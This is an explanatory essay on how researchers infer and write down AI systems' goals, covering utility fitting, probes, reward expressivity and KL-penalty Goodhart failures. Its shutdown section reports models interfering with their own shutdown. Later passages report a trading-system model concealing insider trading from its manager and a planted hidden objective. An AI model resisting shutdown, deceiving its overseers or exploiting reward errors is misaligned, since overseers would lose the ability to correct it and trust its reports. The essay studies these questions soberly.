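Daniel Dennett judges claims about what a system wants by whether treating it as rational, with certain beliefs and desires, predicts what it will do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about the system's real nature. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda go further and hold that a system has a belief or goal to the extent that attributing it helps to predict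 the system's behaviour. On their view, two rewritings of an objective are equally correct if they predict the same actions under every possible change. If the delivery robot recalculates its target distribution whenever a reward changes, it both maximises a penalised reward and matches a target.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block counts against the view that a system has a goal if that goal successfully predicts its behavior. Suppose engineers store a model's reply to every question in an enormous table. The table gives the same replies as the model, so the same goals predict both, but the table only looks things up. If having a goal requires a process that takes the goal into account, successful prediction is not enough. No real table could cover every possible conversation, though, so the case bears more on the meaning of "goal" than on how to test a model.

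Donald Davidson and David Lewis argued, roughly, that an interpreter should attribute to a stranger the beliefs and desires that make the stranger most intelligible, with beliefs that fit the evidence and desires that someone could understand having. An interpreter using this standard can reject many rewritings that fit behaviour perfectly, such as a function that rewards exactly the twitches a creature makes. The interpreter would also take a gambler to believe the true odds rather than to be a wishful thinker who makes the same bets. But this standard doesn't determine whether the robot likes speed or smooth paving, since both are sensible things to like.

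But a trained system may not have sensible aims. An interpreter looking for them might conclude that the CoinRun agent wanted the coin and failed to notice it, when the agent was heading for the end of the level. The standard also relies on a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such assumptions cannot be inferred from behaviour.

Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real internal representations that cause action, a view that *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) contrasts with Dennett's. Fodor's view requires equivalence of mechanism, so two descriptions of a system can both be right only if they describe the same internal states in different notation. A robot that looks up stored route probabilities and one that calculates them from rewards would therefore have different psychologies, even if they have the same policy.

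This requirement may exclude too much. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may find each attack through a new search of possible moves, without any part of it representing discovered attacks in general. An opponent would still benefit from preparing for them. Similarly, a model might reliably bring about an outcome without containing any state that represents it. Developers who found no such state would therefore be wrong to feel safe.

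The remaining position is that sometimes there is no fact of the matter. Someone who left a keycard at home may believe that it is on the bed, in the bedroom or on a flat surface somewhere, and Smith and colleagues doubt that there is a deeper truth about which of these the person believes. They think this limits how precisely anyone can state a belief but does not make beliefs meaningless. If the same is true of goals, choosing between some rewritings of a goal would be like choosing whether to give a weight in kilograms or pounds.

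Adopting this position is risky while a change such as repaving a route would still make the descriptions predict different behavior. An assistant that has to serve a person's goals must also choose between descriptions that predict the same behavior for the rest of the person's life.

### Why models are harder to interpret than animals

Smith and colleagues treat beliefs, desires and actions as linked, so that knowing two helps an observer work out the third. Animals' desires are usually easy to guess, because most involve food, safety, fighting or mating. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, learned habit is the more likely explanation.

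An observer of a language model is usually unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. Training selects for low loss, but that doesn't show that the model wants to reduce its loss. Evolution similarly selected animals for reproductive success, which most animals never think about.

A model's beliefs also depend heavily on its prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. They also gave it elaborate fictional scenarios, such as one about a secret agent guarding documents, and then told it that it could stop role-playing. It almost always went back to calling itself Gemini. A prompt can thus change what a model believes or only get it to role-play, and an experimenter who intends one may get the other.

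Another difficulty is that a chatbot's only actions are statements. People reveal a belief when they act against what they say, but a chatbot that contradicts itself has only produced two texts, and nothing shows which, if either, is sincere. Models that use software tools take actions that could conflict with their statements. Smith and colleagues expect these actions to be more informative but harder to interpret, because realistic settings allow more explanations for the same act.

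### Recovering goals from behaviour

Starace and Soule (2026), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, measured how much of an agent's profile an observer can recover when the experimenters know the true profile. They had a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play 36 characters in a grid world. Each character combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine moral outlooks from Dungeons & Dragons, such as Lawful Good or Chaotic Evil. The paper calls these outlooks "belief systems", although they are closer to values than to beliefs about facts. The characters produced over 1.5 million behavioural sequences, of which 1.2 million remained after filtering.

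Classifiers trained on these sequences identified the motivation 98–100% of the time. The best one identified the outlook only 34.0% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A character who wants speed takes short routes, but one who helps a stranger may be acting from duty, compassion, respect for rules or a wish to keep the world in balance. One type of classifier's accuracy on outlook rose only from 19.2% to 23.0% when the share of squares with a moral encounter was raised from 30% to 81% and the classifier was also given the characters' own questions.

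A better classifier might exceed 34%, so the figure is not a general limit on inference. Some of the labels are also doubtful. In one of the paper's examples, a Chaotic Evil character reports a prison warden's abuse to the authorities, yet this still scored 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with the character's profile. If the model played some villains as decent people, no observer could have recovered their assigned outlook. Chaotic Evil was nevertheless the easiest outlook to recognise, at 59.4%.

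The high accuracy on motivations also did not hold for other models. When Starace and Soule applied the same classifiers to games played by three other language models, accuracy fell to 59–64% for motivations and 11–22% for outlooks. With the largest of these models, the classifier labelled 99% of the games Lawful Good. It had apparently learned how one model plays each character, so a monitor built this way could fail without warning when the model is changed.

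Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, changed the environment as well as watching the agent. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to move to a goal square one step at a time on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. Its moves got worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. This rules out other explanations such as a habit of moving right and down, which would explain the moves on some of the original grids but not on their reflections.

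Adding a key revealed a second influence on the agent's behaviour. When the agent needed the key to open a door, it reached the goal in every run. Without the door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In a maze with two equally short paths, one of which contained a useless key, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of all runs in that maze, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key.

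"It wants to reach the goal square" is therefore a good but incomplete description. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. It might also have treated the key as a hint about what the experimenters wanted. Giving the object a meaningless name would help separate these explanations, because only the first depends on the word "key". None of these tests can show whether the model has any goal apart from following its prompt, because the prompt supplied the goal.

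### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that no prompt had supplied. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which outcome each model would prefer. They then fitted a normal distribution of utilities to each outcome. If the means of two distributions differ by $d$ and their variances add up to $v$, the predicted probability that the model chooses the outcome with the higher mean is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{v})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For example, if the means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, this probability is 84%.

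Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, where the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The largest models also gave their highest-utility option in answer to more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. Some of the fitted values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

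*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that the same utilities fit a model's answers across many separate choices. This consistency is the substantive finding. The existence of a utility function is unsurprising, because any model picks a single-token answer by the same exponential rule that economists use for noisy consumers. The paper also distinguishes this kind of coherence from ignoring features that should make no difference, since a model can be coherent and still be influenced by such features.

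The results depended heavily on the question's wording. A critic who reran the published code suspected that models were choosing the piece of news they preferred, without assuming that the people in the other option would die. When the critic stated that those people would die, GPT-4o's exchange rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and its rate for Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4.

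The paper's first author replied that the options were meant to describe news, so the new wording described different states of the world and a different answer did not contradict the first. The author also agreed that the models have no single utility function, and reported that letting them reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to one. This reply defends the fitted utilities as measurements, but not as measurements of how much the model values a life.

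Another test is whether the utilities affect what a model does when it is not choosing between options. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, telling it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Blind judges compared work done for outcomes the model ranked high with work done for outcomes it ranked low.

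| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| A plea to do well, or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect the difference. The last suggests that the models responded somewhat to what the sponsor would fund. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking is no evidence that the ranking motivates a model elsewhere. This is persuasive for effort, but other behaviour might still follow the ranking. Zhou and Ackerman cite work in which models' advice on donations did match their preferences.

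A single utility function can also fail to describe a model's estimates of other people's preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports asking models how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay \$10 for a mug and \$15 for a lamp, they should pay \$5 to swap the mug for the lamp. The models' answers departed from this pattern too much for one utility function to summarise them. This shows that a model can give fluent numerical answers without drawing them from a single stored scale, though the answers are not evidence of the model's own goals.

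### Shutdown tests

In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, reported that some models interfered with their own shutdown. The models were working through maths problems when they were told that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Many people took the results as a sign of self-preservation.

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar test and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning. When the model did not accept the shutdown, its reasoning was about finishing the maths or saving its progress. It had been told to solve the problems and to accept the shutdown, with no clear ranking of the two. The researchers then varied the instructions and the timing, running each version 1,000 times.

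| Version of the test | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Told beforehand that a shutdown might come and to allow it | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown outranks every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and told that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the maths is finished | 100% |

The measure is strict, so the low figure in the first row includes runs in which the model only tried to hand in its answers first. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also showed no resistance in 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

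If these models had a strong drive to survive, we would expect them to resist as much in the last two rows as in the first, since finishing the maths does not make a shutdown any less final. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the rate of resistance in each of those versions is probably below 0.3%. The tests count heavily against a strong survival drive in these models, but the models could still have a weak one that clear instructions override.

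The result also depends on the wording. Palisade also tried clarifying the instructions, but its versions reduced resistance without eliminating it. The Google DeepMind researchers confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well than their own. Some readers thought the earlier warning was already clear enough. It is also unclear whether the models took the situation seriously. In 89% of the runs where Gemini had been warned and still did not comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

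One critic accepted the numbers but disputed the explanation, arguing that the model had worked out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. The same reasoning would lead an agent with almost any goal to avoid being switched off, so a model could repeat it in every new conversation without a lasting desire to survive. A defender of the Google DeepMind reading replied that it matters whether a goal comes from the prompt or stays with the model across prompts. If developers can set a model's priorities in writing, they can also write that shutdown comes first.

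The two readings predict the same result for every row of the table. Clear instructions would change the behaviour of a model that was unsure which instruction mattered more, and also of a model that preferred to finish unless firmly told otherwise. Instilling the goal through training instead of the prompt could distinguish the two readings, because clearer instructions would then have to overcome the goal instead of only ranking two requests.

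### Reading and changing internal states

The shutdown researchers relied on the model's written reasoning, which is useful evidence but does not always reflect the process that produced the answer. Explanations given afterwards are weaker evidence still. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), an experimenter tells a model to choose one of ten options secretly and to reply only that it has done so. Up to that point, every run has the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run can contain a choice of its own. When asked later, the models named options spread across all ten. When the prompt had assigned them a secret choice, both models recovered it in all 160 cases. A model can therefore make up an earlier intention when asked about it.

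A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B just before it began to reason. On 11-by-11 grids, the better type of probe identified 75.7% of squares correctly. Even on the largest grids, it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average.

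They then worked out the best moves on each reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed map. This helps to distinguish an agent that seeks the goal with a faulty map from one that looks the same from its behavior but does not seek the goal consistently.

The support is only moderate. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal, so some mistakes would fit the wrong map by chance. The real grid also accounted for about 87% of the agent's moves, compared with 82.5% for the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues attribute this gap to reducing a blurred map to a single position each for the agent and the goal. Allowing several candidate positions raised the agreement, but it also lets more moves count as correct.

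A second kind of probe predicted the agent's upcoming moves. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from the model's states before reasoning and 66.5% from its states afterwards, compared with 25% by chance. The earlier states were better for predicting longer plans. From them, the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance.

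A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can replace part of the network's internal state and see whether its behaviour changes. When Arghal and colleagues inserted states from a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place, the model's choice of moves changed only if they altered every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Changing a single layer at the positions where they had read the maps had no effect, so it remains unproved that the model uses those maps to choose its moves.

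Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's fitted utilities from its internal states, more accurately for larger models, but this does not show that those states cause the model's choices.

Other interventions have worked. Arghal and colleagues cite a model trained on the board game Othello whose representation of the board affects the moves it predicts. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* cites research showing that examples in a prompt can create an internal state, which researchers can transfer to a new prompt to guide the reply. Such a state affects the output, but it may be closer to a rule for the next few words than to a goal. One traditional requirement, which the paper takes from Cohen and Levesque, is that an agent keeps a goal until it has succeeded or success is impossible, and then drops it. A state that lasts until the task is complete and then fades is therefore a better candidate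 for a goal than one that only follows the topic.

If engineers lower the stored score for a delivery robot's third route and the robot switches to another route, they know that it compares scores, because a robot with a fixed table of routes would not change its route. This test cannot distinguish a robot that seeks a high reward from one that seeks a low value of that reward's negative, because both descriptions refer to the same mechanism.

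### Training history and the origin of a goal

Developers also know how they trained a model, although the reward they used may be hard to interpret. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) describes a method for translating a reward into plain language. The method compares a model's replies at successive stages of training, concentrating on prompts where the current list of objectives explains the reward worst. A second language model suggests what is changing in the replies. The method then adds to the list the suggestion that most improves the fit, provided that judges can apply it consistently and that it follows a steady trend.

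A new model trained on the resulting list earned more than 90% as much of the original reward as a model trained on that reward directly, across several tasks and reward models. The list and the reward are therefore nearly interchangeable for training in those settings, which is a practical version of equivalence in one environment.

A summary that fits this well can still miss an important objective. In one case, a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness also encouraged models to discuss illegal or unethical acts more freely. Chen and colleagues ran their method 34 times, and it listed some kind of misaligned objective in 58.8% of the runs. The best alternative method, which used 15 objectives written in advance, did so in 44.1%. In a typical run, the misaligned objective had a weight of only 0.08, compared with 0.35 for giving specific and clear advice, so a summary could leave it out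 and still explain most of the reward.

Comparing several stages of training helped in a small check. The full method found critical misaligned behaviour in three of four runs, while a version that used only the first and last stages found it in one. Such training records show which behaviours the reward strengthened, but not whether the model now values those behaviours, values reward, or predicts an author who would behave that way.

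Researchers who lack a known answer to check against can create one by training a chosen objective into a model. Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Marks and others gave a model a hidden objective and asked separate teams to find it with interpretability and prompting tools. Looking for one planted objective is easier than noticing several that nobody anticipated. Smith and colleagues add that training may not produce the objective researchers intend. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably learned a reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

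Shkolnikov argues that even good evidence that an objective drives a model's behaviour does not show where the objective came from. The experiments put two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, in the role of a trading system that has used inside information and must report to its manager. When the manager did not already know about this, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen than when the manager knew. A general tendency to give false answers would not depend on what the manager knew. However, the effect was much larger when the question was phrased positively (59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen) than when it was phrased negatively (8 points and 1 point).

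In another comparison, the trading system always had a motive for concealment, but only some prompts explicitly told it to conceal. Adding the instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Much of the concealment in this test therefore came from the prompt, and the rest could have come from patterns in the training data. Shkolnikov finds that an external source can always account for the objective, because training and input determine a model's responses, apart from random sampling. Shkolnikov knows of no experiment on deceptive behaviour that has established an objective belonging to the model itself.

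This may be too strict, because evolution and upbringing also shaped people's goals, and nobody concludes that those goals are not theirs. Shkolnikov also accepts that deceptive behaviour can do harm wherever it comes from. Its origin matters more for deciding how to correct it. Developers can rewrite the prompt if changing it stops the concealment, but they will probably have to retrain the model if the concealment continues under every prompt they try.

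## Choosing how to write down an AI system's goal

Developers who train a model have to write down what they want from it, usually as a reward function. If they want one particular action in each state, this is easy, because they can give a reward of 1 for each of those actions. But they often accept several policies, or care how the bad ones compare, and reward functions can't express some goals of this kind.

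### A goal that no step reward expresses

Suppose the delivery robot meets pedestrians at both ends of a narrow passage. Its designers don't mind whether it keeps left or right, provided it does the same at both ends. Let $a_L$ and $a_R$ be the rewards for keeping left and right at the near end, and $b_L$ and $b_R$ the discounted rewards at the far end. Then

$$(a_L + b_L) + (a_R + b_R) = (a_L + b_R) + (a_R + b_L).$$

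The two acceptable policies have the same combined return as the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy scored higher than each unacceptable one, the acceptable pair would have a higher combined return, so no choice of the four numbers works.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove this for the opposite goal of acting differently in two states, and show that changing the discount or the transition probabilities does not help. They also give an efficient algorithm that takes a list of acceptable policies and either finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. When they applied it to random lists in small simulated environments, some lists were almost always inexpressible. The inexpressible share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

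The designers could settle for rewarding the robot whenever it keeps left. But if a lorry blocks the left side at the far end, the robot will keep left at the near end and right at the far end, because one reward is better than none. A better remedy is to include the side the robot chose first in its state, and to reward it for choosing the same side at the far end. This requires the designers to know in advance what the robot has to remember.

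Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify the exact conditions under which a goal reduces to reward. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over histories. If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, some utility function $u$ represents them, and paying the agent the change in $u$ at each step turns it into a reward. However, that payment may depend on everything that has happened so far. For it to depend only on the current step, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom. In terms of utility, the axiom requires

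$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big(u(A) - u(B)\big),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are possible futures and $t\cdot A$ is the step $t$ followed by $A$. Putting the same step before both futures may weaken the preference between them, by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, but may not reverse it. In the passage, keeping left at the far end is better after keeping left at the near end and worse after keeping right, so the goal violates the axiom.

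A reward function and a discount can represent any preferences that satisfy all five axioms, though the discount may vary from step to step. The reward is unique except for its scale. Potential shaping would produce a reward that no longer represents the same preferences, because the preferences cover histories of every length, including single steps.

### Constraints, several objectives and risk

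Suppose the robot's operators want as many deliveries as possible, with an average of at most one breakage a day.

| Plan | Parcels a day | Breakages a day | Parcels minus 4.5 per breakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Fast | 10 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Stay in the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the careful plan meets the limit, so the operators prefer it. But if the robot has to spend every other day in the depot, the fast plan averages 5 parcels and 1 breakage, while the careful plan averages 3 parcels and half a breakage, and the operators now prefer the fast plan. Mixing each plan with the same third one has reversed their preference, which violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example.

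Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study goals that combine several rewards. They prove that a single reward function can rank all policies the same way as such a goal only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of the rewards with fixed weights. Apart from degenerate cases, such as a limit that every policy meets, a single reward function therefore cannot express constraints, strict priorities, or goals that judge a policy by whichever reward it does worst on. The result resembles a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining the utilities of several people.

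Risk aversion causes a related problem. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses 0 or 1 as its second reward. Suppose its designers score it by its average total reward minus four times the variance. If it always chooses 1, the average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so it scores 0.5. If it chooses the opposite of its first reward, its total is always 1, so it scores 1. The better policy has to remember the first reward. An agent that maximises ordinary expected reward never needs such a memory, because there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Adding the first reward to the state solves the problem here too.

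More generally, Skalse and Abate show that if two reward functions rank all conceivable runs the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then the total discounted reward under one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the total under the other. A designer therefore can't write a reward whose total is the square root of another reward's total. The first \$100 earned would have to add 10 to the total and the second \$100 about 4.1, so the reward for the same step would depend on past earnings. In some environments the agent's position reveals its past earnings, so the designer can adjust the rewards to match, but those rewards wouldn't have the same effect in other environments.

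### Other ways to specify a goal

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of writing down a goal. They count one way as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The table gives a limitation for each of five of the 17.

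| Form of the goal | A ranking it cannot express |
|---|---|
| Discounted reward for each step | One that changes abruptly when the policy changes slightly |
| Logical formula that a run either satisfies or violates | A strict order of three policies when nothing is left to chance |
| Average reward over an endless run | One that depends only on the first few steps |
| A number for each whole run, averaged | "Succeed at least half the time", with no credit for more |
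| A number for each policy | Some strict priorities between objectives |

The first limitation matters for absolute prohibitions. If a robot that runs forever has a one-in-a-million chance of entering a forbidden lane at each step, it will almost certainly enter the lane eventually. A formula that forbids entering the lane gives this robot a score of 0 and a robot that never enters it a score of 1. With discounted rewards, the difference between the two robots' scores approaches zero as the chance of entering the lane does.

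Objectives with a regularising term, such as an entropy bonus, can also express goals that ordinary rewards cannot, including goals whose only optimal policy is random.

Subramani and colleagues conclude that no form is both highly expressive and easy to optimise. The most expressive forms, such as ranking all policies directly, are probably impractical, so they advise designers to choose a form that suits the task. They also note that most methods of learning a reward from people assume an ordinary reward function. Such a method would have to approximate a person's strict priorities with a reward that allows trade-offs.

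### When two forms share an optimum

The operators can get the careful plan from an ordinary reward by subtracting 4.5 parcels for each breakage, as the table of plans shows. This penalty and the limit then have the same optimal policy, but they have different effects when something goes wrong.

Suppose the operators set the penalty for each breakage 20% too low, at 3.6. The fast plan then scores 2.8 and the careful plan 2.4, so the robot switches to the fast plan and breakages double. If they instead set the limit on breakages 20% too high, at 1.2, the robot uses the fast plan one day in five and breakages rise by only 20%. The penalty works better when the errors are in the other direction. Setting it 20% too high changes nothing, whereas setting the limit 20% too low reduces output by 1.2 parcels a day.

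Training may also stop before the robot has mastered the careful plan. If it can only choose between the fast plan and staying in the depot, the penalty ranks the fast plan higher, while the limit ranks staying in the depot higher. This is why Skalse and Abate compare whole rankings.

Two forms of a goal that give the same whole ranking in one environment may give different rankings when the environment changes. Suppose the designers want the robot to always be able to return to its depot. On a known map, they can list the dead ends and penalise the robot for entering them. If the city then makes a street one-way, an unlisted square may become a dead end, and the penalties will not keep the robot out of it. Skalse and Abate call goals about what an agent could do "modal". They prove that each modal goal has an equivalent reward function in any given environment, but that no single reward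 function works in all environments unless the goal's dependence on the environment makes no difference to the ranking. A robot that works out the dead ends from the current map avoids this problem, but it needs an accurate map.

The operators may also change their minds. Suppose an insurer agrees to cover most of the cost of breakages, so the operators lower the price of a breakage to 1. If they recorded parcels and breakages separately, they can recalculate the scores as 5 for the careful plan and 8 for the fast one. The totals of 1.5, 1 and 0 gave the same ranking at the old price, but the operators can't recalculate the scores from those alone, because a total of 1.5 could also come from one and a half parcels and no breakages.

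### A KL penalty when errors have heavy tails

Developers often rely on the KL penalty to keep a fine-tuned model from producing strange texts that a flawed reward model would score incorrectly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it.) They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a reply and $X$ is the error.

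The result depends on how rare large errors are under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, suppose the reference policy gives a reply with an undeserved bonus of $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A new policy gives such replies with probability $10/t$ and otherwise behaves as before. The bonus then raises the average reward by about 10, whatever the value of $t$. The divergence is approximately

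$$\frac{10}{t}\log\frac{10/t}{1/t^3} = \frac{10}{t}\log(10t^2),$$

which shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows, because the logarithm grows much more slowly than $t$. The last column of the table assumes that true value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. A policy with divergence $d$ can then raise average true value by at most $\sqrt{2d}$.

| Undeserved bonus | Chance of such a reply after training | Rise in average reward from the bonus | KL divergence | Largest possible rise in true value |
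|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the policy is almost identical to the reference policy and its true value has hardly changed, but its reward is 10 higher. Replacing the 10 with a larger number raises the reward further, and the divergence stays small if the bonus is large enough. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, the reward can grow without limit while the divergence approaches zero and the true value approaches one no better than the reference policy's.

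The penalised objective also cannot be rewritten as a target distribution when the reward is heavy-tailed. The rewriting divides by $Z$, the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ under the reference policy, which is infinite for such a reward at any $\beta$. There is then no target to match and no best policy, because another policy always scores higher.

The outcome is much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value. If true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit. But Kwa and colleagues think real errors are probably not independent of true value. Without independence, weakening the penalty may not have this effect, even if the error averages zero at every level of true value. For example, if only mediocre replies have large errors, nearly all replies with extremely high rewards will be mediocre.

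Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light tails. They searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. If 1% of replies used the best sequence they found, the average reward would rise by only about 0.02, at a divergence of more than 13. Their search could not cover every sequence, and future rewards may have heavier tails. The theorem shows only that bad policies with high scores exist, and whether training finds one depends on how the training proceeds.

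Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents this kind of failure but can introduce another. Kwa and colleagues describe a stock-trading agent whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If designers cap its reward for large gains and losses, the agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. A cap is therefore safest when extreme rewards are more likely to be errors than real differences in value.

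### A model's own probabilities as its reward

Some developers avoid reward models by rewarding a language model for text to which it already assigns high probability. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried this for writing in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*. They fine-tuned a model on good examples, froze a copy, and used the log-probability that the copy gave each token as the reward. They found that this reward pushes the model towards predictable, formulaic text, an effect they call triviality bias.

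This happens because the objective has no entropy term. Like an agent that minimises only code length, a model trained on this reward does best by always choosing the most probable option. If the frozen copy gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the model earns the most reward by always choosing the first. It would match the copy's distribution only if its objective also included the policy's entropy.

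Restoring the full entropy term would prevent the collapse but also any improvement, because the best policy would be the frozen copy itself. Restoring it at half weight squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, which makes the model more decisive without removing the alternatives. Wang and colleagues kept a KL penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.001. In the three-word example, a penalty that small, measured against the frozen copy, would still give the first word almost all the probability.

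Training stopped before reaching this optimum, and its early effects were often good. When training started from a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, the log-probability reward raised eight of nine writing scores and lowered one. Entropy fell during training, and in some of the examples Wang and colleagues show, the text became wordier and more repetitive. With another model, the score for literature and the arts fell from 70.6 to 69.6. Language models graded the writing, so these scores measure quality only approximately.

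Wang and colleagues' remedy adds a bonus for words that are more probable under the fine-tuned copy than under the original model, with little weight on words to which the copy already gives a probability close to 1. This raised the literature score to 74.2 and slowed the fall in entropy. The corrected reward still assigns a fixed score to each word in a given context, so without a penalty, always choosing the highest-scoring word remains optimal. The correction therefore favours better words but does not replace the missing entropy term.

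### Behaviour, rewards or uncertainty

These failures have led to different views about what designers should write down. One is that designers should specify behaviour or a distribution of outputs and leave goals aside. For example, Hubinger and colleagues propose getting useful work from a predictive model by conditioning it on a premise, such as a researcher having started a project a year ago. They argue that prediction is a simple objective, so training is more likely to produce a model that has it. A model that optimises only the accuracy of each prediction also gains no accuracy on the current prediction by changing the world to make later ones easier.

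However, designers can condition such a model only on what it could observe. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, designers want a diamond to stay in its vault, but they can only ask for a future in which a camera shows it there. That future may be one in which a thief has put a screen in front of the camera. Heavy-tailed errors in a score cause a similar problem. Kwa and colleagues show that if designers accept only outputs whose flawed score exceeds a threshold, under certain conditions the average true value falls back to what it was without selection as the threshold rises. Describing the target as a distribution does not correct errors in the score that defines it.

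Others would keep an explicit reward because it is easier to inspect and transfer. The operators can read their penalty for breakages, correct it, and give it to a different robot, whereas a finished policy combines the penalty with the robot's map and habits. Developers can likewise test a separate reward model on replies their current model would never write, and reuse it to train a successor. This advantage is smaller when the reward model is a large network that nobody can read, and explicit reward models do not always rank replies better than implicit ones in new settings. The reward is also an incomplete record of the goal, so to transfer the goal reliably, the operators would have to record the discount, any limits, the reference policy and the strength of the penalty for departing from that policy.

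A third approach is to keep several candidate rewards and have the system weigh them by probability when it chooses an action. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a robot's customer cares most about speed and a 30% chance that they care most about quiet. A fast, noisy route is worth 10 in the first case and −20 in the second, and a slow route is worth 4 in both. The fast route averages 1 and the slow route 4, so the robot should take the slow one.

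A designer could replace the two candidate rewards with their average without changing the ranking of the routes. But suppose the robot can also phone the customer to ask what they want, which reduces the reward by 1. A robot that has kept both candidates values calling at $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 4 - 1 = 7.2$, so it calls. For a robot with only the average reward, the answer can't change its choice of route, so calling would reduce its expected reward from 4 to $4 - 1 = 3$, and it doesn't call. The average is equivalent to the pair of candidates only if the robot can't learn more about what the customer wants.

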